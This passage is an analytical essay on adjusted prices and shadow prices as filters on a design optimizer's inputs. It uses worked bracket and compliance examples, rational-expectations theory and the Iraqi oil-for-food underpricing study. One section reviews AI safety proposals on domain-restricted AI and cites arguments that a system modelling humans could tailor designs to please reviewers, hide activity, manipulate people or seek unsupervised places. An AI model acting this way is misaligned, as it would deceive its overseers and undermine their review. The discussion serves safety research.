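# Shadow prices and true-cost accounting as a filter on the inputs of design optimizers

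## What adjusted prices are and why a design optimizer might be given them

An adjusted price is a market price corrected for a cost that the market leaves out. Governments use such prices to choose between public projects, power planners use them to compare coal with wind, and some firms use them to compare suppliers. They could also be inputs to a design optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest-cost design, material mix or supply plan that meets stated requirements.

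A design optimizer that minimizes cost looks for cheap inputs, and some inputs are cheap because of an enforcement gap, the difference between what a rule requires and what local authorities actually make producers do. Lowering cost by moving an activity to where a rule is absent, weaker or unenforced is called regulatory arbitrage, and the optimizer will do it without being told to. Adjusted prices might stop the optimizer from favouring inputs from these places. More ambitiously, they might also stop it from working out where the law is weak, since unadjusted prices contain clues to that. It is far from obvious that one correction can do both.

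### A bracket with two prices

Take a chromium-plated steel bracket. Plating leaves toxic rinse water, and two countries, Strict and Lax, have the same law obliging plants to treat it. Inspectors in Strict visit the plants. Inspectors in Lax do not. The factory in Strict charges €10.00, of which €7.00 covers steel, power and labour, €2.00 covers water treatment and €1.00 is its margin. The factory in Lax has the same €7.00 of inputs and the same margin, skips the treatment, and pays €0.50 more for freight, so its bracket arrives at €8.50. (The figures are invented.) A buyer needs 1,000 brackets. With s brackets from Strict and l from Lax, the program's whole problem is:

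minimize 10.00s + 8.50l, subject to s + l = 1,000 and s, l ≥ 0.

The answer is l = 1,000, which saves €1,500. The program has carried out a textbook case of regulatory arbitrage, even though the problem includes nothing about water, law or inspectors. If it is also allowed to change the design, it will tend to replace painted parts with plated ones wherever the discount on plating is big enough.

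A price like €8.50 combines the resource cost (materials, energy and labour) with transport, taxes, the cost of complying with rules and possibly rents, which are profits beyond what it takes to keep the producer in business. The factory in Lax avoids €2.00 in compliance costs by not treating its water, but the buyer sees a gap of only €1.50 because freight adds €0.50. If the factory's owner knows that competitors charge €10.00, he may well ask for €9.40, which shrinks the gap to €0.60 although the river is no cleaner. *A Social Perspective to CBA*, a textbook chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains that how a tax divides between buyer and seller depends on how strongly each responds to price. There is no reason for compliance costs to behave differently, so a price gap can suggest an enforcement gap but doesn't reliably show its size.

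Prices let buyers act on facts they don't have. In the classic account of this, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among a great many people, and that the price system lets them coordinate without anyone collecting it. When a valuable new use for tin appears, for example, its price rises and people everywhere economize on it, most of them without knowing why. They would do the same if the price had risen because a mine closed.

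Hayek considered this "economy of knowledge" the great merit of prices, and it is a merit in the case of tin. But weak enforcement, like scarcity, reaches buyers only through the price. They will economize on water treatment as unknowingly as they economize on tin, because a price of €8.50 looks the same whether it comes from discharging untreated wastewater into a river or from cheap hydropower.

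### Two meanings of "shadow price"

A shadow price replaces or is added to the market price in a calculation to account for a cost or scarcity that the market price omits. The term also has two more precise meanings, and writers switch between them.

In optimization, a shadow price belongs to a constraint. Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2022), in *Shadow Prices and Optimal Cost in Economic Applications*, give the usual definition: how much the best attainable value of the objective changes per unit that the constraint is relaxed, when the relaxation is very small. If each bracket from Lax puts 10 litres of untreated water into the river and the buyer allows at most 6,000 litres, the program now orders 600 brackets from Lax and 400 from Strict, for €9,100. Allowing another 10 litres would move one more bracket to Lax and save €1.50, so the shadow price of the limit is €0.15 per litre.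 If the buyer dropped the limit and charged the program €0.15 per litre instead, a bracket from Lax would cost €10.00, the same as one from Strict. The €0.15 is what the limit costs this buyer per litre at the margin, given these two quotations. It doesn't depend on what the water does to people downstream.

In public project appraisal, a shadow price is an accounting price that represents a good's value to society. UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, defined it loosely, as any price other than an observed market price, and wanted external effects valued at such prices too. Warr (1974), in *The Economics of Shadow Pricing*, more helpfully distinguished two properties of ordinary prices: they are the rates at which people can exchange goods, and they are signals that people use in making decisions. A shadow price needs only the second property, so nobody has to pay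 it.

The best-known appraisal method of that period came from the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees, who proposed valuing traded goods at border prices, the prices at which the goods enter or leave the country. Warr illustrates the reasoning with a tariff. If a good costs r on the world market and the tariff rate is t, a domestic buyer pays r(1 + t), but the tariff only moves money from one part of the government to another, so importing the good costs the country r. The argument fails if the tariff is high enough to stop all imports, because using the good then no longer affects trade. By 1990 the method had lost ground. *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* (Little and Mirrlees, 1990) traces the rise and decline of project appraisal at the World Bank and elsewhere, with particular attention to how hard shadow prices are to use.

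A shadow price corrects only the omissions its author had in mind. Border prices, for example, don't correct the price of the bracket. The method counts only costs to the importing country, and the river is outside it, so the border price is still €8.50, the lax price.

Warr supplies the best early argument for giving shadow prices to a design program. Engineers, economists and managers usually handle the design, evaluation and operation of a project separately, and shadow prices are used only in the evaluation. But designers already choose among technical possibilities, which is the same kind of decision that evaluators make. Warr therefore thought it "highly desirable" that engineers use the same shadow prices as evaluators, and remarked that this was not common practice. A design optimizer does the engineers' part of the job, so the argument applies to it with little change.

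Warr's warning also applies here. Planners who believed wages overstated the social cost of labour often just halved them in their accounts. Warr pointed out that an adjustment in the right direction can overshoot and leave society worse off than the market price would have. A buyer who doubled every quotation from Lax out of general suspicion would make that mistake, and would reject parts that are cheap there because of hydropower.

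### What goes on top of the market price

The simplest candidate for the correction is the social cost of carbon, the estimated money value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. This value is multiplied by the tonnes of emissions an input causes, and the result is added to the input's price. The correction depends on emissions, not legal compliance, so on its own it leaves the price of the rinse water unchanged.

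DICE, a widely used model of climate and the economy developed by William Nordhaus, computes the social cost of carbon as a ratio of two constraint multipliers, which connects the two meanings of shadow price. The ratio is roughly the welfare lost through one more tonne of emissions divided by the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption. Khabarov and colleagues tested this method on a toy problem with a similar structure, in which the manager of a fruit store decides how many apples to keep for a second period and how much to spray against flies. At the optimum, getting rid of one more ton of flies by spraying costs $1.000, but the ratio of shadow prices gives $0.794. When they wrote the same problem in three other, mathematically equivalent ways, they got 0.767, 1.027 and 1.000. They concluded that the ratio is arbitrary and of no use in applications.

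That seems too strong. In the version that yields 1.000, extra flies reduce the stored fruit in every equation where it appears. In the other versions, they reduce it in one equation but not in another, so it is not surprising that the multipliers disagree. But the practical warning still applies, because a social cost of carbon can depend on how someone chose to write the model's equations, and an optimizer receives only the final figure.

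A due-diligence premium is the extra price that buyers pay for goods whose origin and legality can be documented. Unlike the social cost of carbon, it is something buyers actually pay, so one can observe it without modeling any damage. One could add it to the price of undocumented goods or use the documented price for everything. But the premium combines the cost of obeying the law, the cost of the paperwork, and whatever extra sellers can charge because documented goods are scarce.

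True-cost accounting is the most ambitious of these corrections. It measures the environmental, social and health costs that a product's price omits, and states them in money. It would include the rinse water, the illness downstream and perhaps the wages at the plating bath. This requires data about particular places and producers. Where a supplier has no measured data, the accountant uses a default value, a standard figure for that kind of product.

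True-cost accounting and the social cost of carbon put a price on external damage, the harm that production does to people who are not party to the sale. This is a different quantity from the avoided compliance cost. Treatment that costs €2.00 might prevent €20 of illness, or only €0.20. If a producer charges €2.00 less because it skipped the treatment, adding the price of the damage will not in general cancel that gap.

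### Why anyone would want to hide an enforcement gap

The wish to hide enforcement gaps from a design optimizer comes from an idea in AI safety research, that of building capable systems that know little about people. Correcting a purchase does not require this secrecy.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called one version of this "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it considers nothing beyond these problems. The hope is that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be far less able to deceive its operators. Hubinger warned that such a model might still build a second model that considers the wider world, and that a system whose safety depends on not modelling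 humans cannot help align other AI systems with them.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fuller case. It imagines an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. People review the design before anyone builds it. If the system has a model of what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good, because the system may have tailored it to please reviewers in ways that harm passengers. Without such a model, the review is closer to an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model of humans makes it easier for a system to hide activity from people, manipulate them and infer which loopholes they might overlook. They did not think the case decisive, and they list several reasons why systems without human models would be hard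 to build and put to use.

Neither text discusses inferring law enforcement from prices, but it is a short step from what they do discuss. A system that knows which rules go unenforced knows something about people, such as who inspects, who looks away, and what happens to offenders. It might use that knowledge to look for unsupervised places for purposes other than getting cheap brackets. STEM AI allows engineering, which relies on cost data. A developer who carefully removes history, law and politics from the training data puts some of that information back by giving the system a price list by country of origin.

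An obvious objection is that the optimizer can recover the information the filter removes from the prices by using other data. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty in their own argument: a transit system is for people, so it is hard even to state the task without describing them, and abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who set them. Industrial data reveal even more. Supplier names, delivery times, test certificates and the existence of two versions of one part for two markets all give information about rules and how seriously officials take them. Filtering the price list would hide almost nothing from a large language model trained on a broad sample of the internet, because its training data included many reports on factory inspections. If the filter makes sense anywhere, it is for a system that learns from restricted data from the start, and experiments on filtered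 training data would have to test how well such restrictions hold.

Another line of work keeps an AI's knowledge but removes its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals, and claim that removing any one of them would mitigate most risks of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" explains observations and estimates probabilities. It has no goals and few means of action, but it may know about agents, since they think a system can model an agent without being one. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that this proposal never explicitly sets the scope of its world model, which may therefore include the human social world. The successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit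 that its Predictor forecasts other agents' planning and deception. The training process never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its predictions, which is supposed to leave it indifferent to those consequences. The safety result is conditional, and one of its main ingredients, the procedure for separating what someone claimed from what is true, exists only as a list of requirements.

This helps less with a design optimizer than one would like, because the optimizer is built to pursue a goal, low cost. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule out someone using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. If someone connects a Predictor that has detailed information about inspectors to a loop that minimizes cost, the combined system will engage in regulatory arbitrage again, with better information than before. But the same Predictor could also work as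 a guardrail by estimating the probability that a supply plan relies on illegal dumping. A system that has no information about enforcement gaps could not give this warning. The case for domain-restricted AI has to account for this disadvantage of hiding them.

Hiding the gaps is a form of limiting intelligence, an option the 2025 paper treats more briefly, in which a narrow system is trained on limited data for one task. Bengio and colleagues think such systems might be safe enough to operate if their capabilities are small, though some risk would remain.

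### Correcting the choice and removing the signal

The filter thus has two purposes, and a scheme can achieve one without the other. The first, choice correction, is to stop the optimizer from preferring an input that is cheap because of an enforcement gap. The second, signal removal, is to make it impossible to infer that gap from the prices supplied.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, propose choice correction for optimizers in general. The program minimizes f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x) instead of just f(x), the user's own cost for a plan x. E⁻ and E⁺ are the harms and benefits to outsiders, and the weights γ and δ set how much each counts. Taxes and subsidies can be added as further terms. For the bracket, E⁻ would be litres of untreated water and γ a price per litre. The added terms are meant to change what the program chooses, regardless of what anyone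 could learn from them.

A surcharge can correct the program's choice without removing the signal about the two countries. If the bracket from Lax carries a surcharge of €3.00, the program buys from Strict, as it should, but the listed prices are now €11.50 and €10.00, so the countries still differ, with the sign reversed. Such leftover differences between adjusted prices are called residual variation, and they may follow the enforcement gap as closely as the market prices did. If the buyer instead deletes the country names and shuffles the quotations, it becomes much harder to learn anything about Lax, but the program still buys the €8.50 bracket. A reference price, which is one price per input for every source, removes the difference, but it also removes the 50 cents of freight and every other legitimate reason for preferring one source to another.

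The usefulness of signal removal depends on what the system can do with a price gap. A system may use the gap without representing why it exists. The small program above does this with only two numbers, and choice correction is sufficient for it.

A more capable system may detect that the price gap depends on where a part comes from, but it needs prices for many parts, labelled by origin, to do so. If Lax undercuts Strict on plated brackets, tanned leather and recycled lead, but not on machined bolts, a statistical model can learn the pattern, predict a low price for a plated hinge that no supplier has yet quoted, and steer the design towards that hinge. It can do a good deal of this arbitrage without any concept of law, using only an internal quantity that is high for dirty processes in Lax and low elsewhere.

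Finally, a system may recognize that the gap comes from weak enforcement. To do so, it needs knowledge of statutes, inspectors and penalties, which no price list contains. It can then look for other rules that the same authorities neglect, or expect the discount to end when a new government starts sending inspectors. Signal removal can deprive such a system of evidence about where the gaps are, but not of what it has learned about Lax from other sources. The filter can therefore prevent recognition only to the extent that everything else the system reads is also restricted.

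## A worked example of what each adjustment removes

The price of the chromium-plated bracket combined materials, treatment, freight and a margin. A model with only two parts makes it easier to see what an adjustment does to the part that depends on enforcement:

price = c + e·k

Here c is the resource cost of one unit, k is the full cost of complying with the rule, and e is the share of k that enforcement makes the producer bear. At e = 1 the producer does everything the law requires, and at e = 0 it does none of it. The producer avoids (1 − e)k in compliance costs.

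Let c be €80 and k be €20. Source A has e = 1 and charges €100. Source B has e = 0.25 and charges €85. The €15 difference equals the cost B avoids, 0.75 × €20. An optimizer given only these prices buys from B.

The model has no margins, so B passes on everything it saves. It also assumes that both sources have the same resource cost and that compliance costs rise in proportion to the degree of compliance, although a real plant often either has a treatment tank or doesn't.

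### Four adjustments

These are the prices the optimizer would receive under each adjustment, with the harm charge at two different rates:

| Adjustment | Source A | Source B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 | €85 | €15 |
| Flat surcharge of €30 | €130 | €115 | €15 |
| Harm charge, s = 20 | €100 | €100 | €0 |
| Harm charge, s = 40 | €100 | €115 | −€15 |
| Top-up, with e for B put at 0.5 | €100 | €95 | €5 |
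| Reference price | €100 | €100 | €0 |

A flat surcharge adds the same sum to every unit. A carbon price does this if the buyer charges €100 per tonne and a unit from either source causes, say, 0.3 tonnes of emissions. The optimizer still ranks B above A, and anyone who could infer the enforcement gap before can still infer it. The surcharge may still change the design. If an emission-free substitute costs €95, raising the price of B from €85 to €115 makes the optimizer switch to the substitute, for a reason unrelated to enforcement.

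A harm charge depends on what each source does. Let Q be the harm that one unit causes when its producer does nothing to comply, and suppose that harm falls in proportion to e, so that a unit causes Q(1 − e). If the buyer charges s per unit of harm, the adjusted price is

c + e·k + s·Q(1 − e) = c + sQ + e(k − sQ).

In the second form, e appears only once, multiplied by k − sQ. With Q = 1 and s = 20, this multiplier is zero, so both sources cost €100. With s = 40, the multiplier is −20, so B costs €115 and A costs €100. Like the surcharge on the bracket from Lax, this corrects the choice but does not remove the signal, which is exactly as strong as it was in the market prices.

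A top-up adds the compliance cost that the producer avoided. To calculate it, someone has to estimate e. Call the estimate ê. The adjusted price is then

c + e·k + (1 − ê)k = c + k − (ê − e)k.

If the adjuster correctly estimates e for B at 0.25, the price is €100. If the adjuster overestimates it at 0.5, the top-up is €10, the price is €95, and the optimizer still buys from B. The €5 difference is the part of the enforcement gap that the adjuster missed. So the variation that remains after a top-up comes entirely from the adjuster's errors.

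An optimizer makes this worse by choosing the lowest price. Suppose 20 sources differ widely in enforcement, and the adjuster's estimates of e are right on average, with independent, roughly normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each adjusted price is then off by about €2, but the lowest of the 20 will on average be about €3.70 below €100. The optimizer will choose that source, whose gap the adjuster underestimated most.

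An error in k does a different kind of damage. If the adjuster knows every e but believes full compliance costs €16 instead of €20, B gets a top-up of €12 and costs €97. A source with e = 0.5, whose market price is €90, gets €8 and costs €98. A still costs €100. The sources are therefore still ranked by enforcement, with the least enforced the cheapest.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates avoided compliance costs with a computer program called BEN, one of its *Penalty and Financial Models*. BEN calculates what a violator gained by delaying or avoiding spending on pollution control, and it requires the cost of complying and the dates of violation and compliance. EPA's 2005 notice *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* describes a policy that a civil penalty should at least recapture that gain. The agency makes this calculation for a violator it has already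 caught, but a buyer who wants to add the avoided cost to the price of an imported part has to make it for a plant that inspectors may never have visited.

Of the four adjustments, only a reference price closes the gap between A and B without an estimate of e for either of them. But it also removes legitimate differences between sources. Suppose source C complies in full but has a resource cost of only €70 because its ore lies close to the surface. Its real price is €90, but the optimizer uses €100. The buyer could add each source's actual freight to the reference price, which is harmless as long as freight is unrelated to enforcement, but differences in geology are harder to restore without also restoring the gap.

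A reference price doesn't make the optimizer avoid B either. It gives A and B the same price, so the solver picks whichever source its algorithm reaches first. Someone who sees the real prices and knows something about the suppliers still has to choose between them.

The level of the reference price matters too. The average of the two market prices, €92.50, includes half of B's discount. This makes plated parts too cheap compared with painted ones, so the design will shift towards plating even though the optimizer can't distinguish between sources. A reference price of €100 avoids this but requires the buyer to find a fully compliant source.

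### Damage and avoided cost are different numbers

The harm charge hides the enforcement gap only when sQ = k, that is, when the damage caused by skipping compliance equals the money saved by skipping it. The price that reflects external damage therefore equals the price that hides the gap only by coincidence.

American air pollution data give an idea of how far the benefit of cutting a ton of pollution can exceed the cost. In areas with poor air quality, the Clean Air Act requires large new plants to offset their emissions by paying an existing plant nearby to cut its own permanently. The price of an offset should be close to the cost of cutting one more ton, because a firm that could cut a ton for less would do so instead of buying the offset. Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, compared these prices with estimates of the benefits of cutting a ton,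 which are mostly avoided deaths. They used data for 2010 to 2019 from 16 states and Washington, DC, and converted the prices of permanent offsets into yearly prices. For nitrogen oxides, the benefit was $42,000 to $50,000 per ton, and the average offset price was $1,100 to $4,300. Depending on how they weighted the markets, benefits were 12 to 37 times the price. For volatile organic compounds, the vapours given off by solvents and fuels, benefits were 9 to 29 times the price.

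Suppose the ratio of damage to avoided cost is 12, at the low end for nitrogen oxides. Then sQ is €240, the charge on a unit from B is €180, and B costs €265 against €100 for A. The optimizer will not buy from B, but the difference between the sources is now €165, eleven times the difference in market prices. A harm charge that accurately reflects damage can therefore make an enforcement gap much easier to detect.

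In Houston, by contrast, Shapiro and Walker found that the benefits of cutting volatile organic compounds were about half the offset price. At that ratio, sQ is €10 and B costs €92.50, so the optimizer still chooses B. An economist who cares only about total costs and benefits would accept this, since the rule costs more than the damage it prevents. But the optimizer has chosen an input that is cheap because of an enforcement gap, so the charge has not corrected the choice.

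These ratios apply here only roughly. Offset prices measure the cost of removing one more ton, whereas k covers everything the rule requires, and the first tons are usually cheaper to remove. The benefits also depend on the value placed on a human life, for which Shapiro and Walker used the EPA's figure of $8.8 million. Benefits would equal costs at a value of $0.5 million for nitrogen oxides and $1.1 million for volatile organic compounds. So whether B is cheaper than A after a harm charge can depend on the value the adjuster places on the lives of people near B.

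Even when the damage and the saving are equal for B, they may not be equal for other sources. The harm charge formula assumes that harm falls in proportion to compliance. If harm is instead Q(1 − e)², because the first bit of treatment removes the worst of the poison, a charge of about €26.70 per unit of harm brings B to €100. At that rate a source with e = 0.5 costs about €96.70, so no single rate brings both to €100.

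Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, considered a closely related choice in law, whether an offender should pay for the harm he caused or hand over what he gained. They argued for harm because courts make mistakes. Suppose a person gains $1,000 by skipping a precaution, and the court estimates the gain at $950. If he has to pay only the estimated gain, he keeps $50 and will skip the precaution whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If he has to pay for the harm, even a large error in estimating it will usually leave him owing more than he gained.

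They illustrated this with a population of one million people whose gains and harms are each spread evenly from $1 to $100. With errors of at most $1 in both estimates, liability for the gain leaves social welfare 32% below the best attainable level, and liability for the harm leaves it less than 1% below. When errors about harm can be as large as $25 and errors about gain are still at most $1, the losses are 35% under liability for the gain and 4% under liability for the harm.

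A top-up is a charge for the gain, so it has the same weakness. If the adjuster adds €14 to B's price instead of €15, B costs €99 and the optimizer orders everything from B. A harm charge of €30 could be set almost €15 too low and still leave B more expensive than A. Pricing the damage is therefore safer for choice correction, provided the damage is well above the avoided cost. Signal removal requires the adjuster to charge exactly the avoided cost. The buyer can protect the choice by deliberately topping up too much, but adding €20, for example, raises B's price to €105 and creates a €5 gap in the other direction.

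### How much noise hides

Real prices also vary with order size, timing and haggling. Suppose these add an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of €10, to every price, and that a top-up has left a gap of €5 between A and B. For a single input, the difference between the two prices has a standard deviation of about €14.10, so nobody could detect the €5 gap.

But a design optimizer may see prices for many inputs, and averaging them can reveal a gap that noise hides in any single price. With n inputs from each source, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 10 × √(2/n). For n = 100 this is about €1.40, so a gap of €5 is 3.5 times the standard error, which would almost never happen by chance. With only 32 inputs from each source, the gap is already twice the standard error.

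Cheap hydropower should also lower the price of inputs with no compliance costs, such as machined bolts. A system can therefore distinguish it from weak enforcement by comparing the price gap on 100 inputs with high compliance costs with the gap on 100 inputs that have none. If the first gap is €5 larger, the difference is 2.5 times the standard error, which is now €2.

The calculation assumes that the noise is independent across inputs. If an exchange rate moves all of B's prices up or down together, with a standard deviation of €5, adding more inputs from the same day hardly helps. The standard error for 100 inputs rises to about €5.20, which is too large to detect the €5 gap. Over 50 months of independent movements, the error due to the exchange rate shrinks to about €0.70. Comparing bolts with plated parts removes this error immediately, because the exchange rate moves both sets of prices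 alike.

Deliberately adding noise to market prices is a poor way for the buyer to correct the optimizer's choice. If the noise on each price has a standard deviation of €10, B at €85 still appears cheaper than A at €100 about 86% of the time. The same noise makes the optimizer pick the more expensive of two fully compliant sources 36% of the time when their true prices differ by €5. And if the filter draws new noise for each query, the optimizer can query the same price repeatedly and average the results.

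### What economic theory implies about prices and information

Economists have studied in some depth how much of what traders know can be inferred from prices. The best-known positive result is in Radner's *Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1979). Radner assumes that each asset trader starts with some information about what the assets will be worth, and also looks at prices, using a model of how they depend on everyone's initial information. In a rational expectations equilibrium, these models are correct. Radner showed that if the initial information can take only finitely many forms, then generically there are equilibria whose prices reveal all of it to every trader.

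"Generically" means that the result can fail, but only in rare special cases that a slight change to the economy typically eliminates. Intuitively, a finite number of information states gives a finite list of prices, and two of those prices would be identical only by coincidence. As long as the prices differ, a trader who knows which price belongs to which state can infer the state from the price.

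The harm charge is a small example of the same thing. Suppose B's inspectors are either lax (e = 0.25) or strict (e = 1). The adjusted price is the same in both cases only if sQ = k exactly, so any small change in damage, treatment costs or the charge separates the two prices. But Radner's result doesn't rule out successful filters, because it concerns prices that match by coincidence, and a reference price makes them identical by design.

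A single price of €85 is not enough to identify c and e, because c could be €80 and e 0.25, or c could be €65 and e 1. A second input with no compliance cost can show which is right if the two sources have similar resource costs for it, which is why the comparison with bolts works. *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty* (Allen, 1981) extended the theory beyond finitely many states, and its result also requires that the information have few enough dimensions compared with the number of commodities. A design optimizer with thousands of prices and a few dozen countries meets this condition, which makes it hard to hide information from it.

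Later work found more limits. Allen and Jordan (1998), in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, review a simple example in which no such equilibrium exists, and equilibria in which prices reveal only part of the information. Dutta and Morris separated two assumptions about beliefs, that traders agree on which price goes with which state and that each trader expects a single price in each state. Both matter to the result, and without them an economy with a unique rational expectations equilibrium may have a continuum of equilibria.

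The classic objection to fully revealing prices is about incentives. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, described a market with a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the return on the risky asset, θ, is something traders can learn if they pay a fee. The rest is unpredictable. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which pushes up the price. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and returns go together. They still can't infer θ exactly, because the supply of the asset, x, also varies and they don't observe it. The price ends up carrying the same information as

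θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄),

where a measures how much traders dislike risk, σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of the return, λ is the fraction of traders who have paid, and x̄ is the average supply. The second term is noise. If more traders pay, λ rises and the noise shrinks.

If supply doesn't vary at all, the price has no noise and reveals θ to everyone, so each trader who paid the fee could have learned just as much without paying. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a trader would gain by paying a low enough fee. Neither situation can last, so there is no equilibrium. When information is costly, prices must remain somewhat noisy or nobody would collect it. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this for normally distributed quantities and one particular form of risk aversion, and they acknowledged that they had no general proof.

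Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that the conclusion depends on how closely the asset's value to one trader is correlated with its value to another. If the correlation is not too high, each trader can learn all he needs from the price and his own information, and still have a reason to gather that information. This does not necessarily require noise from traders who ignore the fundamentals.

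In Grossman and Stiglitz's market, information gets into the price because somebody paid for it and traded on it, whereas an enforcement gap gets into the price through costs. A factory that skips treatment learns simply by operating that inspectors don't come, and it saves money by skipping. Nobody needs noisy prices as an incentive to discover this, so the argument gives a filter designer no reason to expect that noise will protect the signal.

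One of their results is more worrying for anyone who wants to add noise. As long as some traders remain uninformed, doubling the variability of supply doubles the number who pay for information, and the price becomes exactly as informative as before. A design optimizer with a fixed price list can't seek more information, but one that can search for inspection reports has a stronger incentive to do so when its prices are unreliable. That incentive is not limited to their model, although the exact offset is.

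Both theories also assume that traders know how prices relate to the facts they want to infer. In Grossman and Stiglitz's account, uninformed traders learn this by observing many prices and the returns that followed. An optimizer given prices but no inspection records has no comparable way to learn that a discount on plating means weak enforcement.

### Other ways the signal gets through

Grossman and Stiglitz also discuss an earlier model of Grossman's in which noise keeps the current price of a commodity from revealing everything. Traders then open a futures market, and the second price eliminates the noise.

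Something similar happens when an optimizer sees both raw and adjusted prices. Say B's raw price is €92 on a bad day, €7 above normal, and its adjusted price under the harm charge of s = 40 is €122. The random €7 is in both prices, so it cancels when the optimizer subtracts one from the other, leaving €30, or 40 × 0.75. Anyone who knows the rate and the harm per unit can then calculate e exactly from a single input. After a top-up, the optimizer can instead work out the adjuster's estimate of e from the difference, so the filter has given it a list of the places where an expert believes the law is weak. A reference price doesn't help if the raw price is also available, because the difference for B is then €15. To remove the signal, the buyer has to remove raw prices from everything the system reads, including old invoices.

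Changes in adjusted prices over time can also reveal enforcement. Suppose B starts to enforce its rule in March, and its market price rises from €85 to €100. If the adjuster updates the estimates once a year, B keeps its €15 top-up, so its adjusted price is €115 until the next update, when it falls back to €100. The jump shows when enforcement changed and by how much, even though the adjusted prices are equal before and after it.

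Missing quotations can be just as informative. A cautious buyer might delete any quotation that nobody can adjust reliably. If B then appears in the list for bolts, springs and castings but never for plated, tanned or smelted goods, its absences closely follow k. A system can still learn from those absences which processes to associate with B, even though the list contains no suspicious price.

### A solver that doesn't learn, and a list without labels

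For a fixed solver, such as the small program that bought the brackets, only choice correction matters, so even a harm charge that makes B cost €265 is acceptable.

Choice correction becomes more delicate, however, because the size of a price difference doesn't affect a linear solver's choice. If nothing limits how much B can supply, the solver will buy everything from B whether B is one cent or €15 cheaper than A. A small error in a top-up can thus undo the whole correction. The remedy is to make sure B's adjusted price is comfortably above A's.

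Removing source labels doesn't correct the choice, just as shuffling the quotations for the bracket didn't, and it makes the gap harder to find. If a learning system is given 200 prices without labels showing which 100 come from B, it can't compute the two averages or compare them using the standard error of €1.40. A chart of the prices wouldn't help much either. When two equally large groups of normally distributed prices each have a standard deviation of €10, their combined distribution has two peaks only if the averages are more than €20 apart, so the original gap of €15 would produce a single peak. A very large sample could still reveal the mixture through the shape of that peak.

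The labels have to be removed completely, though. Replacing "Source B" with "Supplier 17" achieves very little, because the system can still group that supplier's prices and learn that it is cheap whenever a part needs plating. A characteristic freight charge or a habit of quoting in round numbers of a foreign currency can also identify the supplier.

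## Oil under sanctions, where researchers read enforcement from prices

In the worked example, an enforcement gap could be detected from enough prices together but not from any single price. Economists have made this kind of inference from real prices, including those of oil under sanctions. Refiners can often substitute one grade of crude oil for another, and specialist agencies publish prices for each grade.

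### Iraq's official price

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council banned Iraqi oil exports. From March 1997 the Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil again, provided that buyers paid into an account controlled by the UN, which released the money mainly for food and medicine. But Iraq still chose the buyers and proposed the official selling price for each coming month, subject to UN approval. This gave the regime a reason to propose too low a price, because the UN controlled the money buyers paid, but a buyer who got a discount could secretly hand part of it back to the regime.

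In *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, Hsieh and Moretti (2006) estimated that Iraq collected $1.3 billion in bribes this way, about 2% of its oil revenue. They inferred this from public data, without records of the payments. The working paper, Hsieh and Moretti (2005), describes the method at length.

Iraq exported two grades, Basrah Light and Kirkuk. Basrah Light is nearly identical to Arabian Light, a Saudi grade with the same density and slightly less sulphur. The closest match for Kirkuk is Urals, Russia's main export grade. Before the programme, when Iraq controlled its own oil revenue and gained nothing by underpricing, the gap between each Iraqi grade and its substitute averaged about zero. The basic equation is

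ΔPₜ = α + β·Programₜ + εₜ

where ΔPₜ is the substitute's market price minus Iraq's official price in week t, Programₜ is 1 during the programme and 0 before it, and εₜ is random variation. Any permanent difference in quality goes into α, so β measures how much the gap widened.

The price gap between Basrah Light and Arabian Light widened by an average of $2.44 a barrel (β). It widened by $2.07 in 1997–1999 and $3.91 in 2000–2001, but by only $0.68 in 2002. For Kirkuk against Urals, the average widening was $0.69, after correcting for the cost of shipping Urals to Italy.

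The weakness of this estimate is that α removes only permanent differences. The programme's former American overseer told Hsieh and Moretti that Basrah Light had deteriorated until it was closer to another Saudi grade, Arabian Medium. The average underpricing is only $1.24 when measured against Arabian Medium, so about half of the first estimate may have been due to worse oil. Hsieh and Moretti therefore also compared Basrah Light's official price with the price traders got when they resold it, minus shipping. Lower quality should reduce both prices, so it can't explain a gap between them. The gap was $1.64 for Basrah Light and $0.29 for Kirkuk.

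Documentary evidence supports the method. An inquiry headed by Paul Volcker used papers on five purchases of Kirkuk oil by one trading company to calculate that Iraq had underpriced the oil by 25 cents a barrel. The price comparison gave 27 cents for the weeks around those purchases.

Hsieh and Moretti also considered whether Iraq had cut its price to sell more. If so, it should have sold more oil when the gap was wide, but it didn't. When the UN raised the limit on Iraqi exports in 1998, sales rose from 182 million barrels in one programme phase to 308 million in the next, with only a small and brief fall in price. Extra supply of that size could hardly explain a gap of several dollars.

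### From a price gap to a bribe

The price gap measures what buyers gained, and further assumptions are needed to get from there to bribes. Hsieh and Moretti calculated

bribes = Σ (ΔPₜ − α)·Qₜ·γₜ·(1 − ρ)

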